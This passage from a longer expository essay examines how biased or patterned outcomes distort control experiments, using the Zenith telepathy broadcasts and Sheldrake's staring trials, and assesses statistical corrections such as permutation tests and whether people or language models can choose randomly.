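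Aharon and colleagues' results suggest that closely related models are still a worse risk on average than unrelated ones. Using the same model on both sides is the worst choice. If both sides have the same odds, their biases always line up, so the hit rate is above chance unless all options are equally likely. With any other pairing, opposing biases can cancel the advantage.

The two copies will have the same odds only if they receive similar requests. In a real test one would choose a random room and the other would prepare a room for a guest, which could weaken the match considerably. Ballestero and colleagues found that two runs of the same model agreed 12% of the time when both chose at random from a list, but only 4% when one did so and the other tried to give a different answer from its partner. Trying to differ pushes the model towards obscure answers, so a request to prepare a room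 would probably weaken the match less.

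## What has a biased or badly drawn set of outcomes done to real experiments?

The clearest cases come from parapsychology, where researchers test whether people can sense things they have no ordinary way of knowing. For anyone who doubts they can, every trial is a control event. In two well-known series of experiments, the hit rate was above chance, and critics traced the excess to flaws in the outcomes.

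### The Zenith broadcasts

In 1937 the Zenith Radio Corporation sponsored a Sunday-night programme on the American network NBC that tested telepathy on a national audience. Poundstone describes the procedure in *You Don’t Need ESP to Predict Behavior*. Ten "senders" sat in a locked studio in Chicago. In each round, a roulette wheel picked, say, black or white, and the senders concentrated on that colour while listeners at home wrote down whichever one came to mind. Listeners mailed in their answers. Robert Gault and Louis Goodfellow, psychologists from Northwestern University, ran the tests.

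In the first test the wheel produced five outcomes, each black or white, and the majority of the audience was right about four of them. Two weeks later the majority was again right about four out of five, and a week after that about five out of seven. On 24 October the wheel produced circle, cross, cross, circle, cross, and the majority was right about all five.

According to Time's 1938 report *Radio*, 15 broadcasts drew 1,250,000 replies from about 100,000 listeners. The Zenith Foundation, named after the programme, put the odds against coincidence at $10^{19}$ to one.

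The first broadcast had included a negative control. The announcer told listeners that the senders would transmit seven colours, but for the third and seventh the senders just counted to themselves. Nobody wrote in to say that no colour had come through.

Goodfellow soon realised that he could predict the audience's guesses. He asked students, shoppers and businesspeople to make up a sequence of five heads or tails, without mentioning telepathy, and 78% of them began with heads. When the options were light and dark, 66% began with light. When they were white and black, only 52% began with white. With the five symbols on the cards then used in telepathy research, 35% began with the circle, compared with 20% expected by chance.

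The radio audience also preferred an even split between the two options and disliked long runs, as people do in longer series, but avoided perfect alternation. Listeners guessed HHTHT almost thirty times as often as TTTTT, where H and T stand for the two options.

Goodfellow found that the transmitted sequence had no systematic effect on these preferences, and *Randomness and Coincidences* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2001), which models 20,099 of the responses, repeats the finding. This is probably the best evidence against telepathy in the series, since telepathy should have pulled the guesses towards the sequence sent that evening.

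The audience therefore did well when the wheel happened to produce a sequence it liked. The sequence of 24 October was well mixed and began with a circle. On 21 November the wheel gave five circles and then a cross, and the majority was wrong on four of the six. On 12 December it gave two tails and then three heads, so the many listeners who had started with heads could not have a perfect score. Goodfellow counted ten popular sequences and five unpopular ones among the fifteen. If the two kinds were equally likely, a split at least that favourable would occur about 15% of the time.

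### A million guesses about fifteen sequences

The roulette wheel was a sound way to choose outcomes. Its choices were random, so the expected hit rate was exactly the chance level, whatever guessing habits the listeners had. The mistake was to treat a million guesses about fifteen sequences as a million independent tests.

Time reports 572,873 correct answers, 4,658 more than the 568,215 expected by chance, or an excess of about 0.4 percentage points. If every choice had been between two options and every guess independent, the standard deviation would have been about 530. Luck would then produce an excess this large, 8.7 standard deviations, about once in $10^{18}$ attempts. Odds as long as Zenith's require assumptions like these.

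But whenever the wheel landed on heads for the first choice, about 78% of the audience got that choice right. The fifteen sequences, mostly of five to seven choices, took perhaps 80 spins in total, and the audience's score depended on how those spins landed. If the audience typically split 60 to 40, each spin would put the hit rate for that choice 10 points above or below 50%. The average over 80 spins would then have a standard deviation of $10/\sqrt{80}$, or about 1.1 points, so an excess of 0.4 points would not be unusual.

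The audience can also be scored as a single guesser, with the majority's choice as its guess on each spin. Poundstone gives the majority's score for five broadcasts with two options, including the bad one in November, and the majority was right on 20 of 28 choices. A fair coin would do at least that well in about one of every 56 sets of 28 flips. Even that figure overstates how surprising the result is, because these broadcasts are among the most striking in the series.

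Parapsychologists call the problem the stacking effect. Psi Encyclopedia's *Dealing with the Stacking Effect* illustrates it with three people who all make the same guess about one two-way target. Their probability of scoring three hits is 1/2, compared with 1/8 for three people with separate targets. The expected number of hits is 1.5 in both cases.

The effect is much larger with more people. Suppose 1,000 assistants each independently prepare one of the four meeting rooms for the same visitor. They share a habit of preparing rooms 1 to 4 with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 50% and 20%. A fair four-sided die then sends the visitor to one room.

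| Room drawn | Probability | Hits among 1,000 assistants | Distance from 250, in standard deviations for independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | about 100 | −11 |
| 2 | 25% | about 200 | −3.7 |
| 3 | 25% | about 500 | +18 |
| 4 | 25% | about 200 | −3.7 |

The four results average 250 hits, exactly the chance level. But a researcher who treats these as 1,000 independent tests will expect between 223 and 277 hits, and will almost never see a number in that range. Whichever room comes up, the assistants will seem to do far better or far worse than chance.

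For $N$ forecasters who all guess the same $D$ fair draws, the variance of the overall hit rate is

$$\operatorname{Var}=\frac1D\left[\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(q_i-\frac1k\right)^2+\frac1{Nk}\sum_{i=1}^{k}q_i(1-q_i)\right],$$

where $q_i$ is the probability that a forecaster guesses option $i$. The first term in the brackets comes from the shared habit and does not shrink as $N$ grows. With one draw and 1,000 assistants, the standard deviation is about 150 hits, compared with 13.7 for independent tests. Hiring another million assistants would barely change the spread of the hit rate. It would take about 121 visitors, with all 1,000 assistants guessing each time, to measure the hit rate as precisely as 1,000 visitors with one assistant each.

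If the assistants had no habit, the first term would be zero and they could safely share a draw. So this fault also depends on a shared bias, but only the forecasters share it, not the outcome maker.

The Zenith excess has not held up in far larger tests. Radin (2019), in *Tricking the Trickster*, reports on two online experiments that offered five options per trial and collected 114 million trials from an estimated 200,000 people. The overall hit rate was consistent with chance, although Radin reports a small sequential pattern.

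### The staring experiments

Some experiments have also had patterned outcomes. The biologist Rupert Sheldrake designed a test of whether people can feel someone staring at them from behind. One person sits with their back to another, who either stares or looks away on each trial, often following a printed list. The first person guesses each time whether the other is staring. These guesses are about the present instead of the future, but the arithmetic is the same, and the chance level is 50%.

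Sheldrake published 24 lists of 20 trials each for the public to use. Sheldrake (2001) explains in *Experiments on the Sense of Being Stared At*, a reply to critics, that the lists came from standard random number tables but that he balanced them on the advice of two sceptical researchers, Richard Wiseman and Matthew Smith. Wiseman and Smith had got a positive result with unbalanced random sequences in a staring experiment that measured skin resistance. They noticed that staring trials had come before non-staring trials more often than the reverse, and suspected that people had relaxed as the session went on. Sheldrake therefore used equal numbers of staring and non-staring trials, and made 12 of the lists the inverse of the other 12.

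The lists also had too few repeats. Marks and Colwell (2000), in *The Psychic Staring Effect*, counted how often the same instruction came twice in a row. A random list of 20 trials has 9.5 such repeats on average, but the 12 lists they examined had between six and nine, with an average of 7.42. The lists therefore switched between staring and not staring 61% of the time, about as often as people do when they make up coin flips.

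Sheldrake attributes the shortfall in repeats to the balancing, but that can explain only about a quarter of it. Ten staring and ten non-staring trials in random order would still average nine repeats, and inverting a list doesn't change the number of repeats.

Colwell, Schröder and Sladen (2000), in *The ability to detect unseen staring*, tested what people could do with these lists. Twelve volunteers who believed in the effect sat with their backs to a one-way mirror, and each went through the same 12 lists in the same order. For the first three lists they got no feedback. For the other nine, a monitor showed "correct" or "false" after each answer. Marks and Colwell give the average scores for each block of 60 trials:

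| Block | Feedback | Right on staring trials | Right on non-staring trials | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 16.4 | 13.5 | 49.9% |
| 2 | yes | 17.3 | 13.7 | 51.5% |
| 3 | yes | 17.8 | 15.3 | 55.1% |
| 4 | yes | 18.7 | 16.0 | 57.8% |

Over the three blocks with feedback, the volunteers averaged 98.7 correct answers out of 180, compared with 90 expected by chance. A result like this would occur by luck less than 0.1% of the time.

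The pattern in the lists was strong enough to produce these scores. With feedback, the volunteers were in the same position as someone guessing a coin that switches sides 60% of the time. Guessing by ordinary habit is then right about 52% of the time, and always guessing a switch is right 60% of the time. The volunteers' scores started near 52% and rose towards 60%. Without feedback, they lacked this advantage and scored at chance.

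In a second experiment the team used sequences from random number tables and gave feedback throughout. The volunteers neither beat chance nor improved. Marks and Colwell conclude that the volunteers in the first experiment had learned the patterns in the lists, perhaps without noticing.

### Sheldrake's reply

Sheldrake objected that someone who learns a pattern should improve on both kinds of trial, whereas the volunteers had improved significantly only on staring trials. Colwell and colleagues also describe the gain as limited to staring trials. But in the table, the average number of correct answers rose between the first and last blocks by about 2.3 on staring trials and 2.5 on non-staring trials.

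The scores in the two columns started at different levels because the volunteers said "staring" about 55% of the time, with or without feedback. This preference raises the score on staring trials and lowers it on the others, so the difference between the columns isn't evidence against learning. With only 12 volunteers, though, the averages are rough.

His criticism of the second experiment is better. Schröder, a graduate student, did the staring in the first experiment, but Sladen, who favoured the pattern explanation, did it in the second. Sheldrake suggests that Sladen's doubts weakened the effect. That will persuade only people who already believe the effect is real, but the starer and the lists both changed, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Sheldrake also points out that the team could have checked whether the volunteers scored more hits where the lists were most predictable,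 such as after two identical instructions in a row. That would have tested the explanation more directly than a new experiment did.

The pattern explanation also can't account for most of Sheldrake's own evidence. In more than 5,000 of his trials the starer tossed a coin each time, and in more than 10,000 others there was no feedback. Both sets gave positive results. When he compared trials with and without feedback at a London school, using the balanced lists, the boys were right 53.6% of the time with feedback and 54.9% without it.

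Marks and Colwell had argued that guessing habits that resemble the lists could push scores above or below chance even without feedback. That can happen with a few lists, but Sheldrake's 24 lists come in inverse pairs, which prevents it if people use every list equally often. Whatever 20 answers a child gives, the scores on a list and its inverse add up to 20, so the average is always 50%.

Some other fault is therefore more likely in the trials without feedback. In the London school, the starer sat one or two metres behind the subject, knew the right answer and wrote down the guess, so the starer could have given away the answer or recorded the guess wrongly. Colwell suggested in Times Higher Education's *Tests disprove we have eyes in back of our heads* (2000) that subtle cues might have told some people whether they were right, which would have let them learn the lists after all. Sheldrake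 replies that tests through closed windows also gave positive results. The sources of those results remain in dispute, but when a coin decides each trial, patterned outcomes can't explain a high hit rate.

### More draws cure only one of the faults

The Middlesex experiment also had Zenith's fault, to a small degree. All 12 volunteers faced the same 240 instructions, so their 2,880 answers were not 2,880 independent tests. The two faults can occur together, but making an experiment longer affects them very differently.

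Take the 1,000 assistants again, and suppose that the test runs for 100 days with a new visitor each day. If a die picks the rooms, about 95% of such tests will give an overall hit rate between 22% and 28%. The wild results from a single draw have mostly averaged out. If instead a researcher picks the rooms with the same habit as the assistants, the expected hit rate is

$$0.1^2+0.2^2+0.5^2+0.2^2=34\%,$$

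and about 95% of tests will fall between 31% and 37%. Running the test for longer narrows that range around 34%, so the researcher only becomes more confident of a false result.

A better analysis can also protect an experiment with too few draws, at least against false alarms. Psi Encyclopedia recommends keeping everyone's guesses fixed, repeating the random draw on a computer 10,000 times or more, and counting how often the score is at least as high as the real one. With a single visitor who went to room 3, a quarter of the repeats would match the 500 hits, so the result is no evidence of any ability.

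This works because anyone can simulate a fair die or a roulette wheel, but there is no way to rerun the choices of the researcher who picked the rooms by hand. If the computer simulated a fair die instead, its scores would centre on 25%, and the assistants' 34% would look like a real ability to predict.

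## Which wrong conclusions follow, and can the bias be measured and subtracted?

In an invented example with the four meeting rooms, a researcher picks the visitor's room by hand on 400 control days, choosing rooms 1 to 4 with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 50% and 20%. The assistant prepares them with probabilities of 15%, 20%, 45% and 20%. It has no information about the researcher's choices, but both choose room 3 most often, so the expected hit rate is 32%. Suppose the assistant gets exactly that, 128 hits.

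### A leak that isn't there

The researcher expected about 100 hits. A fair draw would produce 128 or more only about once in a thousand runs, so the researcher concludes that information is leaking. They take away the assistant's calendar, reword the messages and replace the scorer, but the hit rate stays at 32%.

That should count as evidence against a leak, but real leaks can be hard to remove. Sarkar and Vafa removed the company's name from extracts of 100 earnings calls, and GPT-4 still identified the company 70% of the time. When they also removed product names, it identified the company 61% of the time. A researcher who knows of such results can keep suspecting a subtler leak for a long time, and may discard a sound test.

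### An ability that disappears

Another researcher accepts 32% as the score of an assistant without foresight and uses it as the baseline for ordinary days. On those days visitors choose for themselves and use the four rooms equally. The assistant works out the right room from the calendar on one day in ten and is right a quarter of the time on the rest, so its hit rate is

$$0.1+0.9\times0.25=32.5\%.$$

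Luck would give about 100 hits in 400 days, or 25%, so 130 hits is strong evidence of an ability. The same result looks like no ability at all if it is compared with 32%.

The subtraction goes wrong because the control days have a bias that the ordinary days lack. If visitors favoured room 3 as much as the researcher does, 32% would be the right baseline. Opposed habits cause the opposite mistake. If they push the control score down to 18%, an assistant with no ability will still score 25% on ordinary days and seem to have some.

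### An unfair comparison

Suppose that a language model picks the rooms and the researcher tests two assistants, neither of which has any information about which rooms were picked. One assistant runs on the same model and scores 32% on control days, while the other runs on an unrelated model and scores 25%. The related assistant's higher score will look like a leak if the researcher is checking for leaks, and like better forecasting if the same days count towards a ranking of forecasters.

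*Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024) found a real ranking that depended on a shared lean, although nobody had picked the outcomes. The study compared PaLM 2, an early Google model, with a prediction market in which more than 2,000 Google employees trade play money. On 78 events, the model had a Brier score of 0.122 and the market 0.133. This score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better.

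But most of the events didn't happen, and PaLM 2 tended to give low probabilities. When Pratt and colleagues reversed each question to ask whether the event would *not* happen, the model's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to only 86% on average. Its score on the reversed questions was 0.181, much worse than the market's. The market also scored better, at 0.175 to PaLM 2's 0.196, when the researchers gave equal weight to events that happened and events that didn't.

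The lean doesn't explain all of the model's success. The published scores imply that about a quarter of the events happened. A forecaster that always said 25% would therefore have scored about 0.19, and PaLM 2 did much better. Equal weighting is also debatable, because it penalises a forecaster for correctly expecting most events not to happen. Reversing the questions avoids this flaw and is enough to show that the model's first place depended on the wording.

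### The case for correcting the score

A researcher who knows about the bias can try to subtract it, and for some habits this works completely. A kitchen scale that reads two grams heavy is still usable once you know the error. The habits show up in the records, which list every room the researcher picked and every room the assistant prepared. The researcher can also make the correction years later with little work, whereas drawing new outcomes means running a new experiment.

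The simplest version replaces the chance level of $1/k$. Let $\hat p_i$ be the share of control days on which the visitor went to room $i$, and $\hat q_i$ the share on which the assistant prepared it. The new baseline is

$$\hat H_0=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\hat p_i\hat q_i.$$

In the example this comes to about 32%, and the apparent leak disappears. Meteorologists make the same kind of correction. *Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) describes a common score for rain forecasts that subtracts the hits expected from a random forecast with the same frequencies.

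This corrects for shared favourites, but it can also hide a real leak, for example when the assistant favours room 3 because it has read a note in which the researcher wrote "mostly room 3".

It also ignores the order of the outcomes. Suppose only rooms 1 and 2 are open for eight days, and that the researcher and the assistant both alternate:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
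| Visitor's room | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Prepared room | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The hit rate is 100%. Each side used each room half the time, so the corrected baseline is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=50\%$, the same as the original chance level. The correction therefore removes none of the excess of 50 percentage points. If the assistant had started with room 2, the hit rate would have been zero.

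### Shuffling the outcomes

A permutation test looks more thorough. The researcher keeps the assistant's rooms in order, shuffles the visitor's rooms among the days, counts the hits, and repeats this thousands of times. If few shuffles produce as many hits as the real order did, the researcher concludes that the assistant knew something.

Psi Encyclopedia describes a permutation test, which shuffles the observed outcomes, as a slightly more conservative alternative to simulating new draws, because it adjusts for outcomes that came up unevenly by chance. The average hit rate over all possible shuffles is exactly $\hat H_0$, so the test corrects the same bias as the frequency correction. It also shows how much the hit rate would vary by chance if the order of the outcomes were random.

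For the eight alternating days, there are 70 ways to arrange four 1s and four 2s, and only one of them matches the assistant every day. The test therefore gives a p-value of 1/70, or 1.4%, and the researcher reports a leak.

The same 1/70 comes up in a famous experiment in which the statistician Ronald Fisher gave a lady eight cups of tea, four with the milk poured first, and asked her to say which four. Hemerik and Goeman (2019), in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea*, point out that a lady who can't taste the difference has a 1/70 chance of getting every cup right even if she prefers a certain order, because the experimenter puts the cups in random order. But nobody randomised the alternating rooms, so if both sides always alternate and each is equally likely to start with either room, they match on all eight days half the time.

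Unlike the rooms, the cups are exchangeable. Outcomes are exchangeable if every reordering of them is equally probable, so that 1, 1, 2, 2 is as likely as 1, 2, 1, 2. Romano and Tirlea (2020) show in *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* that permutation tests keep exactly to their stated error rate when the data are exchangeable, but that without exchangeability, a test for correlation between successive values can raise false alarms almost every time. Rooms drawn with a fair die are exchangeable whatever the assistant does, so its habits can't raise the test's error rate.

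Shuffling fails worse when outcomes depend more strongly on earlier ones. Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, generated pairs of unrelated series in which each value was the previous one plus a random step. A permutation test that should have raised false alarms for 5% of pairs raised them for 94% of pairs with 100 values per series, and for all 300 pairs with 500. Successive room choices depend on one another far less. If two people each switch between two rooms 60% of the time, without seeing each other's choices, shuffling understates the normal spread of the hit rate by only about 4%.

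Indirect tests that read traces inside a system are at greater risk because such traces often change slowly. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026), a study of how brain recordings follow natural stimuli, compares several ways of estimating what correlations would arise by chance. Random shuffling gave by far the narrowest range, which makes ordinary correlations look significant.

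Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, proposes sliding one series along the other instead of shuffling it, then checking whether the two match better at the true alignment than at the others. In simulations with two-valued series that changed slowly, the test falsely flagged 10 of 1,000 unrelated pairs and detected 869 of 1,000 related ones. It also wouldn't flag the alternating assistant, because sliding the rooms by two days gives an equally perfect match. But the statistical properties of one series must stay constant over time, and the test can't correct for anything that affects both series on the same day.

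### When both sides see the same thing

The researcher and the assistant in the earlier example respond to frost in the same way, so they reach a hit rate of 34% without any leak. Each uses every room equally often over the year, so the frequency correction gives a baseline of 25%. Shuffling gives the same baseline because it moves rooms picked on frosty mornings to mild ones. More generally, Ai and Niu (2026) explain in *Conditional independence testing through marginal permutation* that shuffling a variable destroys its link with the context, so ordinary permutation can fail when the context is related to both variables.

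A researcher with weather records can shuffle the frosty mornings and the mild mornings separately. The baseline then rises to 34% and the excess disappears. Grouping days by the previous day's room would account for the alternating rooms in the same way.

Hamill and Juras recommend the same remedy for weather forecasts. They imagine two islands where forecasting is impossible, so each island's forecasts are random draws from its own climate. If the average temperature is one standard deviation above zero on one island and one below on the other, forecasts of "above zero" or "below zero" will be right 73% of the time. A correction that pools the islands puts chance accuracy at 50%, so the forecasts appear to have skill. Scoring each island separately shows that they have none.

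This requires a record of the context, with enough days of each kind. Frost is easy to record but the researcher's mood isn't, and if the exact temperature or the wording of a message matters, hardly any two days will be alike. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that tests which need no further assumptions are possible when the context falls into distinct groups, but not when it varies continuously. Shah and Peters proved the underlying result in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018). In the meeting-room example, if a test limits false alarms to 5% no matter how a continuous context affects both sides, it will detect any real leak at most 5% of the time.

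*Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (2026) qualifies this a little. If the false-alarm rate only has to approach 5% as data accumulate, some test can do better than chance against every kind of leak. But this guarantee doesn't limit the error rate at 400 days, so it is little help to someone with only that much data.

In practice, statisticians add assumptions. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) assumes that behaviour changes smoothly with the context, so that days with similar temperatures are nearly interchangeable. *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (Berrett, Wang and colleagues, 2018) makes some shuffles more likely than others, using an estimate of how the shuffled variable depends on the context, and errors in that estimate can produce extra false alarms. Ai and Niu keep the ordinary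 shuffle but rescale the test statistic, and when the context matters, their method also depends on modelling the context's effects well enough. If the rooms were picked by hand, the researcher would have to model their own habits.

The problem is much easier when the rules that generated the random outcomes are known. Harris and Miller (2023), in *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series*, consider experiments in which a subject's choices and rewards carry information about earlier stimuli. They regenerate the stimuli using the experiment's own rules, constrained to fit the recorded choices and rewards. With simulated subjects who couldn't see the stimuli, one such test gave 40 false positives in 1,000 sessions at the 5% level. A variant that ignored each trial's reward when regenerating its stimulus gave 303. The correct version assumes only the rules of the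 randomisation, but there are no written rules to rerun when a person picks rooms.

### A second forecaster as the baseline

A second forecaster can help when nobody knows which context matters. The researcher gives another assistant the same messages on the same mornings, but makes sure it has no access to the information that may have leaked. If frost affects its responses as it affects the first assistant's, its score will include that effect, even if nobody recorded the weather. Arunkumar and colleagues did something similar with their memory-free models.

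The comparison works only if the two assistants have the same biases. If the second leans less towards room 3 and scores 28%, the four-point gap from the first assistant's 32% will look like a leak. Pratt and colleagues' prediction market was similarly an imperfect baseline, because its average forecast was 33% and PaLM 2's was 25%.

A second assistant from the same model family as the first isn't necessarily a good match, because models in one family can differ in which numbers they pick most often. An exact copy has the same number preferences, but if the leak came through the training data, the copy has the leak too. A researcher who doesn't know where a leak might be can't be sure that any second assistant is free of it.

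### When nobody can redraw the outcomes

Correction may be the only option for archived data. A corrected result is better than an uncorrected one, as long as readers can tell which assumptions it depends on.

Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *What is a randomization test?*, use the term "randomization test" only for tests based on a physical act of randomisation. They call a test that rests on an assumption instead a quasi-randomization test, even when the computation is identical. In their example, six wards of an Australian hospital lost their weekend services one at a time, in random order. In an unadjusted comparison of lengths of stay, shuffling the order of the wards gave a p-value of 0.083. Shuffling the months or the wards in which patients had stayed, which nobody had randomised, gave p-values that rounded to 0.0000. But the wards had different specialties, so treating them as interchangeable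 was questionable.

A report on archived control events should therefore state who or what picked the outcomes and what instructions they had. It should give the raw hit rate alongside the result of every correction, including the unfavourable ones, and list what both sides could see, whether or not anyone recorded it. It should also estimate how strong an unrecorded habit would have to be to explain any excess that remains. Suppose there are four rooms and the hit rate is still seven percentage points above chance after correction. A shared response to something like frost would explain that excess if it moved each side's probabilities by about 13 percentage points, from 25% to 38% for two of the rooms and to 12% for the other two. If a shift of that size seems plausible, the researcher can report an unexplained excess but can't claim a leak.

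Outcomes picked by a language model can be easier to correct if the researcher kept the exact model, the full requests and the settings. The researcher can then rerun every request many times and compare the real hit rate with the hit rates on the new outcomes. This accounts for everything in the requests that influenced the model. But if the model almost always picks room 3, the reruns will reproduce the original outcomes, leaving nothing to compare. Harris and Miller had the same problem in a task where the reward always revealed the stimulus, so only the original stimuli fitted the record.

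## Can instructions, training or reasoning make a person or a model random enough?

Correcting for a picker's habits requires knowing them, so a picker without habits would be better. Training brings people closer to that, and several methods do the same for models. But most of these methods make a list of outcomes look more random, while a control event needs outcomes that the forecaster can't predict.

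### Practice and competition

Neuringer (1986), in *Can People Behave "Randomly"?*, suggested that people may be bad at behaving randomly because they have never had proper practice, just as most people are bad at the violin. Seven college students pressed the keys 1 and 2 as randomly as they could, in 60 blocks of 100 presses. Neuringer compared the blocks with the output of a software random number generator on five statistics, such as how often the student switched keys. Every student differed from the generator on at least two. Unusually, they tended to switch too rarely, perhaps because hitting the same key several times quickly is easy.

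The students then saw a table after each block comparing their statistics with the generator's. They also got advice from the experimenter and the promise of an extra $15. All seven eventually produced 60 blocks in a row that matched the generator on all five statistics, after less than six hours of training on average.

Four high-school students did the same with ten statistics and little advice. At first, three of them differed from the generator on all ten, and the fourth on eight. They also learned to match it, but along the way they satisfied the feedback with blocks that fell into the right categories in the right proportions, even though the most extreme blocks were more extreme than any the generator produced. They needed feedback on that as well, and nearly 35 hours of practice in total.

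The skill partly faded without feedback. When the college students later worked without the table, two of the seven still passed on all five statistics. The group failed on an average of one, compared with four before training.

The effect of training also extended only partly to new tests. Neuringer checked the high-school students' final blocks with eight tests that had not been used for feedback. Two students passed all eight and two passed six. But when Neuringer joined each student's blocks into one series of 6,000 presses, all four failed the tests for dependence on the presses four and five places back. Their feedback had measured dependence on the presses one and two places back.

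Those failures may be harmless in practice. With 6,000 presses, a correlation of 0.026 is enough to fail the test, and a forecaster who exploited it would be right only 51.3% of the time. The students' correlations could have been larger, but failing the test doesn't show that they were.

The more serious problem is that a series can pass the tests and still be predictable, as with some software generators. Neuringer points out that someone could pass by reciting a memorised list of random digits, and an observer who knew the list could predict every press. The tests also cover only the presses, so they would not detect a habit like favouring sunny rooms on frosty mornings.

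Competition helps people too. In 1992, Rapoport and Budescu reported that people playing matching pennies against each other relied less on their earlier choices than people told to imitate a coin. The players still weren't fully random. Researchers picking rooms don't have the players' incentive to be unpredictable, because they have no opponent who can beat them by predicting their choices.

A well-trained person might be random enough for a short test with two options, but the training would take most of a working week.

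### Settings and prompts for models

Raising a model's temperature may not make its answers random enough. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked models to answer 1 with a stated probability and 0 otherwise. When that probability was 49%, the models answered 0 almost every time. Setting Gemini 2.5 Pro to its maximum temperature made essentially no difference. That fits the earlier calculation that GPT-4o would have needed a temperature several times higher than its provider allows.

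Better instructions don't help much either. Jang and colleagues tested seven changes to the prompt on GPT-4o, using five requested distributions. With a plain request, the average total variation distance from the target was 0.52. It stayed at 0.52 when the prompt told the model about its bias, and fell to 0.50 when the prompt included examples. Step-by-step reasoning did best, at 0.43, which is still very far from the target. Guiding the model through a proper sampling algorithm gave 0.48. Such algorithms start with a random number, which the model had to make up, so the bias entered at the first step.

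Base models' choices are closer to uniform than those of instruction-tuned models, but they are still predictable. When Jang and colleagues asked three base models for a random number from 1 to 5, their distances from uniform were between 0.11 and 0.18, compared with 0.40 to 0.80 for the instruction-tuned versions. A forecaster who knew a base model's most frequent number could therefore be right up to 31% to 38% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 20% by chance.

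Asking for many values at once gets the overall frequencies closer to the target, and Yang and Zhang's results show how. When they asked for two answers in one response, with the stated probability of 1 just under 50%, the first answer was nearly always 0 and the second nearly always 1. The average was about right, but both answers were almost perfectly predictable.

Longer responses had a milder version of the same fault. Yang and Zhang asked five models for ten answers per response, each with a 15% chance of being 1. Truly random draws would contain exactly one 1 about 35% of the time and three or more 1s about 18% of the time. Four models produced exactly one 1 far more often than 35% of the time, while Qwen 3 produced no 1s in 98.8% of its responses. If a list nearly always contains a single 1, a forecaster who has seen that 1 can be fairly sure that the remaining answers are 0s.

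Asking for a long list and picking one answer from it at random is unnecessary, because a researcher who can do that can pick a room at random without the list.

### Algorithms carried out in words

A more ambitious remedy takes a standard algorithm for correcting biased samples and has the model carry it out in plain language. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, call their version verbalized rejection sampling. Suppose the target is to produce 1 with a probability of 75% and 0 with a probability of 25%. The steps are:

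1. A program proposes a 0 or a 1, each with a probability of 50%.
2. The model reads a description of the target, a description of how the proposal arose, and the proposal itself.
3. The model decides whether to accept the proposal.
4. If it accepts, the proposal becomes the outcome. If not, the program makes a new one and the process starts again.

With target probabilities $P(x)$ and proposal probabilities $Q(x)$, the model should accept a proposed value $x$ with the probability

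$$A(x)=\frac{P(x)}{M\,Q(x)},$$

where $M$ is the largest value of $P(x)/Q(x)$. Here $M=0.75/0.5=1.5$, so the model should accept every 1 and a third of the 0s. Out of 600 proposals, it would accept about 300 ones and 100 zeros, which is the required 75%.

Xiao and colleagues tested the method on four models, using 101 target probabilities from 0 to 1. For Llama 3.1 70B, it reduced the average gap between the requested and observed share of 1s from about 20 percentage points to 6. For all four models, it cut the error by more than half in most cases.

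It is surprising at first that the method helps, because deciding whether to accept a 0 one time in three is itself a biased coin flip. It helps partly because one of the two values should always be accepted, and the models handled that case well, so their bias affected only the other value. The models didn't have to get the mathematics right, since Llama often worked out the wrong acceptance probability, and the results got slightly worse when the researchers made it use the correct formula.

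For a control event, the method adds nothing to a fair draw. The target and the proposal are both uniform, so $M=1$ and the model should accept every proposal. All the randomness comes from the program. Xiao and colleagues mention that the proposals could also be half 0s and half 1s in a fixed arrangement. With a uniform target, a model that followed the method perfectly would then output a fixed list. The researchers developed the method for settings where a model can't call a tool, and it makes sense there for uneven targets.

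Another method needs no outside source of randomness. The model writes a random-looking string of characters and turns it into a choice, for instance by converting the characters to numbers, adding them and taking the remainder after division by four. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) note in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* that models do better when told to do this.

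The arithmetic explains why it can help. Suppose each character in a string is 1 with a probability of 60% and 0 otherwise, independently of the others. With $n$ characters, the total is odd with the probability

$$\tfrac12\left(1-(-0.2)^n\right).$$

For four characters this is 49.92%, so the bias has almost disappeared. But this assumes that the characters are independent, and they may not be, since GPT-4o produced nearly identical lists of numbers. Identical strings lead to identical rooms. A forecaster with a copy of the model could also run the same request many times to see which room comes up most often. The method may well be good enough for adding variety to a story, but to use it for a control event, the researcher would still have to show that the strings are unpredictable.

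### Choices that only look mixed

Longer reasoning has no reliable effect. Xiao and colleagues had models write up to 500 words of reasoning before giving a 0 or a 1. This helped Llama 3.1 slightly, did not consistently help GPT-4.1 nano or Qwen2.5, and sometimes made the bias worse.

A model's own description of its choice is no more reliable. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) gave models forced choices with no correct answer, such as whether a school should hire Mary or James to teach maths. Even when the models said they were choosing at random, or were told to, their choices were far from uniform.

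Games should give a model more reason to mix its choices, and models often work out that they should mix them. In a version of matching pennies that Yang and Zhang used, the models derived the correct probability for each option but didn't choose at those rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 took the option with the higher probability.

*Do Language Models Mix?* tested six recent models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and distinguished choosing the right odds from following them. In the simplest version of its game, matching on either option wins the same prize, and a player can avoid being exploited by choosing each option half the time. When the models reasoned first, their pooled choices in the matching role were split almost evenly.

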